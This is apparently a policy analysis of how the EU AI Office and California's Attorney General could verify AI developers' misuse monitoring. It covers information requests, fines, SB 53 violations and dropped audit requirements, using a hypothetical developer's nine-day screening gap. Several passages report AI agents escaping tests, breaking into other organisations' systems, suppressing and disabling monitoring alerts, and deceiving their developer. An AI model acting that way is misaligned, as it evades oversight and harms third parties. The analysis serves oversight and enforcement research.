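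Evaluators' access under Article 92 probably differs across the parts of a monitoring system. A classifier that blocks replies before they reach the customer is close enough to the model that a provider would struggle to keep evaluators away from it. Access to logs on the same servers is less certain. The review queue and the number of analysts on duty seem to fall outside Article 92, which mentions internal safeguards and procedures only as a subject for the structured dialogue before an evaluation.

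But the AI Office doesn't need Article 92 to get staffing figures, written procedures or exports from the queue. These are all information, so it can ask for them under Article 91. An official with access to the queue could open any flag from any day, whereas with a request for information, Northmoor's staff would run the search and the AI Office would have to trust that they had sent everything. It could reduce this problem by naming the flags it wants, for instance every flag from ten dates that it chose at random.

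### Can the AI Office inspect a company's premises?

For models, Articles 91 to 93 do not give the AI Office the power to visit a company's analysts at work and ask to see yesterday's flags. Such visits would mean officials did not have to rely on what the company had selected. The Digital Omnibus gives the Office this power for AI systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, which includes consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT. The table compares the two sets of rules.

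| | Models (Articles 91–93 and 101) | A developer's own AI systems (Articles 75a–75c) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer a request | Yes | Only if the AI Office asks by decision |
| On-site inspection | No | Yes, at premises in the EU |
| Power to order a company to keep data | None stated | Yes |
| Daily penalties until the company complies | Article 101 mentions them, but doesn't say when they apply | Up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover |
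| Highest fine for a misleading answer | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million |

During such an inspection, officials can examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and the police may help if the company obstructs them. But the duty to deal with systemic risk belongs to the model's provider, so the AI Office couldn't openly inspect a chatbot company to check whether it meets that duty.

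The AI Office might be able to check misuse monitoring indirectly. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards against this. The Omnibus' introductory notes list "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible safeguards, and suggest that a provider that controls its system, for example through a website, could also track and report misuse. An inspector checking a chatbot under this ban would have good reason to look at flags, review queues and analysts' decisions. If the team that does this reviewing also handles requests for help with cyberattacks, the inspector would learn a lot about that work too. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, but a company would probably object if an inspection for one duty led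 to a case about another.

The premises also have to be in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, and an inspector who enters a European sales office may not find anyone who reviews flags. Inspectors can still examine data wherever a company stores it, so an office with computer access to the queue of flags might be enough.

### Orders and binding commitments

The Act makes it hard for the AI Office to order a company to improve poor monitoring. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request three kinds of measure. It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It can ask for measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

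The first kind of measure doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duty to deal with misuse that poses a systemic risk. To have Northmoor fix its classifier, the Commission would therefore need the second kind, which requires an evaluation first. The nine-day gap is a fault in the company's operations, so an evaluation of the model alone might not reveal it. Even if it did, nine days without screening might not amount to a serious concern for the whole Union. The Commission could, without an evaluation, ask Northmoor to restrict the model, but this would be disproportionate because engineers had already repaired the fault.

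Commitments may be a better route. During a structured dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer measures against a risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding. Northmoor might promise to screen all traffic, to tell the AI Office within two days if screening fails and to send it a monthly count of flags. A vague framework would then matter less, because the company would also be bound by more specific promises. The company also benefits, because the Commission declares that there are no further grounds for action.

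The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a case if a company breaks its commitments, or if the decision was based on incomplete or misleading information. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine Northmoor for the broken commitment itself. The Omnibus explicitly allows such fines for AI systems. For models, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure that the Commission requested, which may not cover a commitment that the company volunteered. The Commission could still fine Northmoor for any breach of the Act that the commitment was supposed to fix.

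The regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the provider appears to have broken the Act. A provider might challenge such an order in court, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures.

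### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit therefore applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. If Northmoor has a turnover of €2 billion, it can be fined up to €60 million. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

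The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same for all four. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for unanswered requests and refused access, but the current text of Article 101 does not contain these figures. Mondaq attributes them to a different article, which covers AI systems, and agrees that a model provider could be fined up to 3 per cent for ignoring a request.

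A misleading answer about monitoring could therefore lead to as large a fine as bad monitoring. This should make companies careful about what they tell the AI Office. It may also make their answers less informative, because a lawyer worried about the fine will prefer "we review flags promptly" to a number that could turn out to be wrong. The AI Office can address this by asking specifically for the number.

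To fine a provider, the Commission has to show that it acted "intentionally or negligently". It could therefore fine a developer for negligence if the developer barely looked for misuse, whereas a fine for concealing incidents would not apply. If Northmoor believed it had a 10 per cent chance of a €20 million fine for neglecting its monitoring, it would have reason to spend up to €2 million to avoid that risk. Whether a developer was negligent would depend largely on what the Commission and the courts decided a careful developer would have done, and the Code of Practice only calls for monitoring that is "appropriate".

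Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be at most 50 pages, not counting evidence. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, but only its outside lawyers and experts may read the full versions of some of them. When setting the fine, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made, including those in a code of practice. The company can then challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

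The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ended to impose a fine. The five years start again if the Commission requests information or access, invites the developer to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, up to a total of ten years. If Northmoor's nine-day gap ended in March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032. A request about the gap sent in March 2031 would extend the deadline to March 2036. Time spent in court doesn't count toward these limits.

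The evidence may not last five years. If Northmoor deletes its conversation logs after a few months, the AI Office could still open a case in 2031 and find that nobody can say what passed through the API during those nine days. The AI Office can order the provider of an AI system to keep its data, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no such power for models. An early request for information also helps here, because the AI Office will at least have a copy of whatever the company sends.

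### What the AI Office has asked so far

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but that the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company. When both companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer, the companies told the Commission before they told the public. On 31 July, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally", The Indian Express reported.

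The Commission sent the first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. Mätzler gives that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent the requests that week.

In an interview reported by Euractiv, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public. A separate, larger group of more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

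Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This is a reasonable way to save work, but a company that has explained its monitoring in meetings may never have had to give that explanation in a formal reply. If the explanation was misleading, the Commission would have a weaker case for a fine than if the company had given it in response to a request under Article 91.

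Public accounts give the topics of the requests but not their wording, so it is hard to tell how detailed they were. A developer could answer a question such as "How do you monitor the use of your model?" by describing its system, which would show that monitoring exists. The AI Office would learn more about whether the system is actually running from daily counts, review times and a list of outages. Mätzler's remark that the request was less simple than its title suggested may mean that it went into some detail.

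In November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* also reports that on 6 November the AI Office had already sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents of recent months, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office had also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and what they knew about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

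The follow-up questions are mainly about agents that escaped from tests and seem to have little to do with customers who misuse a model, but they show how the AI Office treats information from developers. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, an honest answer to the AI Office can still be wrong, and the threat of a fine for misleading information won't make it much more accurate. The same is true of answers about customer misuse that Northmoor's classifiers never flagged.

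Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon in November suggest that the Commission had not opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI. She said that the first steps are always requests for information and that it is "also possible" to start investigations. Some news reports have overstated the Commission's actions, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which said in October that it had opened an investigation into the two companies. A company might refuse to answer the follow-up questions on the ground that its tests fall outside the Act, since it is disputed whether the Act covers testing.

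### Can the AI Office check the answers?

The AI Office now has replies from some of the world's most capable companies and must decide whether to believe them. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the unit supervising systemic-risk models was small and that the AI Office had too few resources. He cited a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has since made the AI Office responsible for many AI systems as well as models. It says that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but gives no figure.

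Checking misuse monitoring need not take a large staff. If an official needs 15 minutes to read a flagged conversation and judge whether Northmoor's analyst made the right decision, a sample of 400 flags would take 100 hours, or less than three weeks for one person. Reading daily counts would take much less time. Finding people with the right expertise is harder. Someone has to know what a real attempt at a cyberattack looks like, and someone else has to know how a company's records can include everything the regulator asked for and still omit an entire route of access.

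The scientific panel can help with some of this. It has 60 independent experts, and the AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). His tasks include testing and evaluating models. Such experts are well suited to finding out what a model can do. Checking whether a developer's monitoring complies with the rules is closer to an auditor's work, and the Commission may have to look outside the panel for it.

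Other people can also report problems to the AI Office through three channels. The complaint tool is open to anyone, but covers AI systems and not models as such. A second channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. Such a company might notice, for example, that the developer never reacted when an attacker took over the company's account. The third, the whistleblower tool, is for people who work with providers of models or systems, and is probably the most valuable of the three for misuse monitoring. Only Northmoor's own engineers know about the nine-day gap, and one of them could tell the AI Office which dates to ask about. The AI Office could then request the figures for those dates, and Northmoor would have to admit the gap or risk a fine for hiding it. The tool depends on employees knowing that it exists and trusting the AI Office to keep their names secret.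 The Commission promises to treat reports confidentially.

In November 2026, three organisations wrote an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's governments. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed it. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with the Act's other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They object that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Pour Demain is one of the three organisations, so the letter is not independent of the call for 160 staff.

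The letter's examples of claims to verify are the computing power that a developer uses and the results of its evaluations, but the objection applies even more strongly to misuse monitoring. If the AI Office doubts an evaluation, it can get access to the model and run the tests again, but once the logs of past monitoring are gone, it has only the company's account of what the classifiers flagged and how the analysts responded.

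The Commission has a reasonable case for starting with dialogue. Companies may speak more freely when their answers are less likely to be used as evidence against them, and taking each company to court would leave a small office little time for other work. Less than three months passed between the first requests and the open letter, which is not long to analyse detailed replies. But dialogue and requests for information both depend on what companies report about themselves. The AI Office can check those reports without waiting for a suspected breach, by asking for the raw counts behind a few of the statements and comparing them with what whistleblowers, victims and business customers report. If the figures don't match, Article 92 allows the office to go further, because the information it received under Article 91 was insufficient.

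## What would California's Attorney General have to prove?

The EU's AI Office can question a developer it doesn't suspect of anything, and the Commission can fine the developer for a misleading answer. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power. To penalize a developer that neglects its monitoring, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has to prove in court that it violated the law.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four violations. A large frontier developer is liable if it:

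- fails to publish or send a document that SB 53 requires, or produces one that falls short
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. According to the National Law Review, private parties cannot sue over noncompliance. If criminals used Northmoor's model to attack a hospital while its classifiers were off, the hospital could not sue Northmoor under SB 53.

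The Commission has to show that a provider acted intentionally or negligently, but section 22757.15 doesn't require California's Attorney General to show either. It also doesn't require proof that anyone was harmed.

### What would prove each violation?

Failure to publish or file a required document is the easiest violation to prove. Anyone can check a developer's website for its framework and the transparency report that must accompany each new model, and the Office of Emergency Services knows which risk summaries it has received. But none of these documents has to describe misuse monitoring, so a developer could submit everything on time and hardly look at its customers' traffic. The rule that developers must publish a justification for changes to their framework within 30 days is more useful. If Northmoor replaced its 24-hour limit for reviewing flags with "promptly" and missed that deadline,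 an archived copy of the old web page would be most of the evidence.

To prove that a developer failed to report an incident, the Attorney General would need to show that a critical safety incident occurred and that the developer discovered it but did not report it within 15 days. An analyst's message to a manager could show that the company knew. A developer that failed to look for incidents, and so never discovered one, would not have committed this violation.

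The definition of an incident is also narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. An event that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 comes closer to the definition. AI agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The Attorney General would have to show that the agents used deception outside a test designed to provoke it, and that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

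Failure to follow the framework is the violation that best fits poor monitoring. In version B, Northmoor promised to screen all traffic. The Attorney General could prove a violation with the framework's text and the daily counts of requests served and scored, which differ on the nine days when API traffic bypassed the classifiers. Under version A, both sides would need expert witnesses to argue about what "respond appropriately" means.

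### When is a statement about monitoring false?

Section 22757.12(e) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it implements or complies with its framework. The prohibition doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

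The rule also covers statements outside the framework, including blog posts and help pages, where companies are sometimes more specific. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its blog post mentioned "automated monitoring" and "enforcement pipelines including threat intelligence", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, describes classifiers that detect signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. An investigator could check this by asking how many requests the classifiers marked as high-risk and how many of those went to GPT-5.2.

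OpenAI might answer that such a page has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53 treats a cyberattack as catastrophic only if it is unsupervised and very destructive, so a help page about everyday hacking may fall outside the rule. It would be safer for the Attorney General to challenge a claim that OpenAI followed its framework, since the framework is by definition about catastrophic risk.

The timing of a statement also matters. Suppose Northmoor stated on its website that classifiers screen all traffic, which was true until the software update that let API traffic bypass them. A court would have to decide whether leaving the sentence online for nine more days amounted to making a false statement. If Northmoor later announced that it had screened all traffic throughout the quarter, the Attorney General would have a much simpler case.

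Northmoor could still argue that the error wasn't material, because the classifiers worked on 83 days out of 92. That argument seems weak for cyberattacks, since the attacker in Mandiant's case needed less than six hours.

The good-faith exception has two conditions, and a developer has to meet both. Consider the executive who approved the announcement about the quarter:

- If engineers had told her about the gap, she did not act in good faith, and one email could prove it.
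- If nobody had told her and she approved the sentence without asking anyone to check, she may have acted in good faith, but a court could find the statement unreasonable.
- If she had asked for the daily counts and an honest mistake in them hid the gap, the exception would probably protect the company.

The exception therefore gives companies a reason to check their claims before making them, but also a reason to claim less. A company that has never measured its recall would struggle to show that it was reasonable to publish "we catch nearly all attempts", but it can avoid the problem by not mentioning recall.

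### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides. The allegation concerns safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, but a case about misuse monitoring would raise the same problems of proof.

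OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project interpreted this rating as requiring safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

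OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines a High cyber rating with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it.

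Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

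If the Attorney General sued over this, the first argument would be about what the framework meant. Internal drafts and emails might show how OpenAI's staff understood the sentence before the release. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it can't measure directly. The Midas Project's point that OpenAI can't prove the opposite wouldn't be enough, because the burden of proof would be on the state.

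The Attorney General could also bring a false-statement claim. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards". This could mislead readers if OpenAI left out safeguards its framework required. But the same report explained how OpenAI understood the requirement, which would help the company show that it acted in good faith. A claim that OpenAI failed to follow its framework looks stronger, because the good-faith exception applies only to statements. An honest misreading of the framework could still be a violation, although a court might treat it as less severe.

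The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have acted publicly on the claim since. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Calvin made a similar argument in Fortune (2026) about the model OpenAI had been running internally. He thought it appeared to meet the framework's definition of "Critical", a level at which OpenAI must have safeguards in place before continuing development. In both disputes, the framework's duties depended on how OpenAI rated its own model.

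### Where would the evidence come from?

For most monitoring failures, the Attorney General would first have to hear about the problem from an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior that the company has violated SB 53, or punish them for doing so. They need only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation and don't have to show that it put anyone in danger, so a Northmoor employee could report the nine-day gap even if no attacker had used it.

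An employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue, and the rules of proof favour the employee, who has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then needs "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. The court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees and can grant temporary relief before the case ends.

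Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give anyone who uses it a monthly update on its investigation, and must share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could matter in a false-statement case. If an engineer reported the nine-day gap through the channel, Northmoor's directors should know about it within about three months, and they could hardly claim good faith if the company then announced that it had screened all traffic.

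SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover everyone who knows about a failure. An analyst who looks for people seeking help with biological weapons is probably a covered employee, but an engineer who maintains the software that routes API traffic or a reviewer who works for an outside contractor may not be. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees who report violations.

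Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are a second source. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public, and it can pass them on to other state agencies. But the form covers only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to cover how the company found out or how long the misuse had gone on by then, so the Attorney General would have to ask for that separately.

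From January 2027, the public should learn slightly more from two annual reports. The Office of Emergency Services must report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed. Both will contain only anonymised totals, so readers won't be able to tell which developer had a problem. Comparing the two may still be useful. If the Attorney General had reviewed 20 whistleblower reports in a year when the Office of Emergency Services had no incidents to review, legislators would have good reason to ask what the employees were complaining about.

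A developer that redacts its framework must keep the full text for five years. If Northmoor had published version B with the 24-hour limit blacked out, the Attorney General could use the full text to prove what the company had promised. But the five-year rule covers only the redacted information, and SB 53 doesn't require Northmoor to keep the logs that would show whether it met the limit.

The Attorney General would probably need a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, to get either the full text or the logs. SB 53 doesn't create this power, but his office already has it. At the end of September 2026, the office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) doesn't name the statute behind the subpoena.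 The most likely basis is section 11180 and the sections after it in California's Government Code, which let the heads of state departments demand records before filing a lawsuit.

The office is also preparing to analyze the information it receives. Hirst and Hossain, writing for the law firm Jenner & Block, report that Attorney General Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

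The office's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The office says it doesn't know how many incidents there have been because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI disagrees, and told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office. During the inquiry, OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

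### Why the state sued OpenAI under other laws

California Attorney General Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about agents that escaped from tests. Its title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's ceiling of $1 million.

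The older laws cover conduct that SB 53's definition of an incident leaves out, and they offer broader remedies. Section 22757.15 provides only for a penalty, whereas under the older laws the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 doesn't limit remedies under existing law, so the Attorney General can bring both kinds of claim against the same company.

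The allegations resemble the ones he would make under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by claiming that it monitored its models robustly. No court has ruled on any of this yet. A ruling on those claims may indicate how judges would read section 22757.12(e), although the two laws are worded differently. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

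According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledges that it learned its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Similar evidence would be useful in a case about customer misuse. When a victim notices an attack before the developer does, a court can see that the monitoring missed something without needing an estimate of recall. If a hospital traced a break-in to an account that Northmoor had never flagged, the Attorney General could use that as evidence.

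Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In November, Public Citizen and three other organisations prepared a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, set out in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups can't claim SB 53's penalty, but they can ask a court for an injunction against the companies.

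Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the legislature to expand SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained or evaluated. The state could then enforce a monitoring duty that doesn't depend on a company's own framework. As OpenAI describes it, though, the duty wouldn't cover customers' use of deployed models.

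### Would the penalty deter a developer?

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could save $50 million by not monitoring for a year. A fine deters it if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than $50 million.

In the EU the maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million for this developer. If the chance of paying it is just over 8 per cent, the expected fine is about $50 million, which is enough to make monitoring the cheaper choice. That chance covers every step from discovery to judgment. If the AI Office had a 30 per cent chance of noticing the failure, a 50 per cent chance of bringing a case once it had noticed and a 50 per cent chance of winning, the developer would face a 7.5 per cent chance of paying. The expected fine would be $45 million, and skipping monitoring would still be slightly cheaper.

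In California, a single $1 million penalty cannot deter this developer, because even if it were certain to pay, it would still be $49 million ahead. To deter it, the state would have to prove more than 50 violations, so the outcome depends heavily on how a court counts them. SB 53 has no rule for counting them. The table shows four ways to count a year without monitoring, with the maximum penalty for each violation.

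| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole year | 1 | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| Each quarter | 4 | $4 million | Cannot deter |
| Each day | 365 | $365 million | About 14 per cent |
| Each day for each of four models | 1,460 | $1.46 billion | About 3.4 per cent |

The developer would argue for the first row. Section 22757.15 ties the size of the penalty to the violation's severity, which suggests that a failure lasting a year is one severe violation rather than 365 small ones. The Attorney General could reply that a company that promises to screen all traffic breaks that promise again every day. But no court would count each unscreened conversation as a separate violation, because the penalty would be larger than the world economy.

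The number of violations may also depend on how the developer worded its promise. Northmoor promised to review every flag within 24 hours, so 60 late reviews might be 60 violations, with a maximum penalty of $60 million. If it had promised only to review flags promptly, the same 60 delays would look more like one violation.

All of these figures are maximums. If a court counted each day as a separate violation but set the penalty at $100,000, a year without monitoring would cost $36.5 million, which is less than the developer saved. The EU's advantage also shrinks if the Commission fines below the maximum. A fine of 0.5 per cent of turnover would be $100 million, and the developer would need to face a 50 per cent chance of paying it for the expected fine to match its savings.

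Besides the penalty, a developer that is caught could lose customers and face lawsuits under other laws. Suppose the news drove away customers worth 1 per cent of turnover, or $200 million. With a single $1 million penalty, the loss would be $201 million, and a 25 per cent chance of it would be enough to deter the developer. A court order to hand over the $50 million saved would not be enough by itself unless the developer was certain to be caught, but legal fees, claims by victims and court-ordered changes could push the total much higher. SB 53's penalty is a small part of what a company in OpenAI's position stands to lose. OpenAI was already facing suits from at least eight states over harm to ChatGPT users when California sued, Associated Press reported.

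However, bad publicity and claims by victims mostly follow visible harm. OpenAI apologized, changed its policy and was sued over the Tumbler Ridge case because eight people had died. If Northmoor's nine-day gap became public and nobody could identify an attack that had got through, few customers would leave and no victims could sue. Its main legal risk in California would then be the penalty under SB 53. If a court treats a year without monitoring as one violation, each developer that skipped monitoring would pay less in penalties than it had saved, even if the state caught them all.

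## Why does SB 53 require no audits, and which American laws do?

California's Attorney General often has to wait for an employee or a victim to tell him that a developer has broken its framework. An annual audit by an outside firm would give him a regular source of evidence. The text of SB 53 required such audits for less than two months in the summer of 2025, before legislators removed the requirement. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

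### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, proposed audits in 2024 in a broader bill, SB 1047. The June 2024 text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), required developers to implement their safety protocols as written. This included "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate". Under this wording, Northmoor could have audited itself and decided that an outside auditor wasn't appropriate.

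Other parts of that text would have helped more with monitoring. A protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. Northmoor's version A would have failed this test because it promises only to "respond appropriately" to misuse. A senior executive also had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company complied with the law.

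SB 1047's audit requirement was firmer by the time the bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's later bill, describes SB 1047 as requiring independent audits of developers' compliance. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, raising two objections unrelated to audits: it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing, and it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models.

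After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In a June 2025 report, the group recommended more openness about safety practices but warned that this wouldn't be enough, because developers can disclose only what they know. It also wanted outsiders to assess the risks.

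### How SB 53 gained and lost its audit clause

Wiener used SB 53 to put many of the experts' recommendations into law. The bill's text of 8 July 2025 didn't require audits, and the Assembly's privacy committee saw this as a gap. By the committee's hearing on 16 July, he had agreed to add an audit requirement.

The committee argued that the public shouldn't rely on developers to assess themselves, just as a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams. It also borrowed the experts' arguments for outside assessment, but those were mainly about testing models. For example, the experts pointed out that thousands of people are willing to look for dangers in AI models, far more than any company employs. Those people could try to get Northmoor's model to help with a cyberattack, but they couldn't discover that its classifiers had missed nine days of API traffic. Discovering that takes a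 compliance review, in which someone with access to the company's records checks whether the company has kept its promises.

From 2030, the clause would have made each large developer hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have had access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, and would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of AI models. The audit report had to cover:

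- whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety protocol over the past year
- any part of the protocol that was too unclear for the auditor to tell

The rule on unclear promises would have addressed a weakness that SB 53 still has. An auditor might have found no violation of version A but would have had to report that its promise was too vague to check.

The July text also covered more misuse monitoring than the final law does. It required developers to describe "in specific detail" the procedures they would use to monitor critical safety incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk included a model assisting in a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, so an attack that a criminal directed step by step could have counted.

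The public would have seen little of the audit results. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary, exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General would have published only anonymised information from it. An auditor who knowingly left out a material fact would have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

The main objection at the time was that hardly anyone was ready to do the audits. When the experts published a draft of their report in March 2025, some commenters said that the field of outside evaluators was immature, standards were lacking and access to models was hard to get. The committee responded by delaying the audits until 2030. It argued that helping a market for auditors grow was a proper job for government.

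A shortage of auditors seems less serious when only a few large developers need them. Suppose ten companies qualified and each yearly audit took five people three months. The audits would take 150 months of work a year, or about 13 people working full time. People with the right skills may still be hard to find.

Legislators removed the audit clause on 5 September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's vote, lists the removal without giving a reason. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Legislators seem to have dropped the audits as part of a general narrowing of the bill, perhaps to reduce opposition or avoid another veto.

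The business groups wrote their July letters before the bill included an audit requirement and their September letter after the requirement was removed, so the letters don't settle why SB 53 requires no audits. The groups did object to compliance costs and to having to reveal trade secrets and security measures. The concern about secrets is a weaker argument against audits than against publication, because a contract can require an auditor to keep information confidential.

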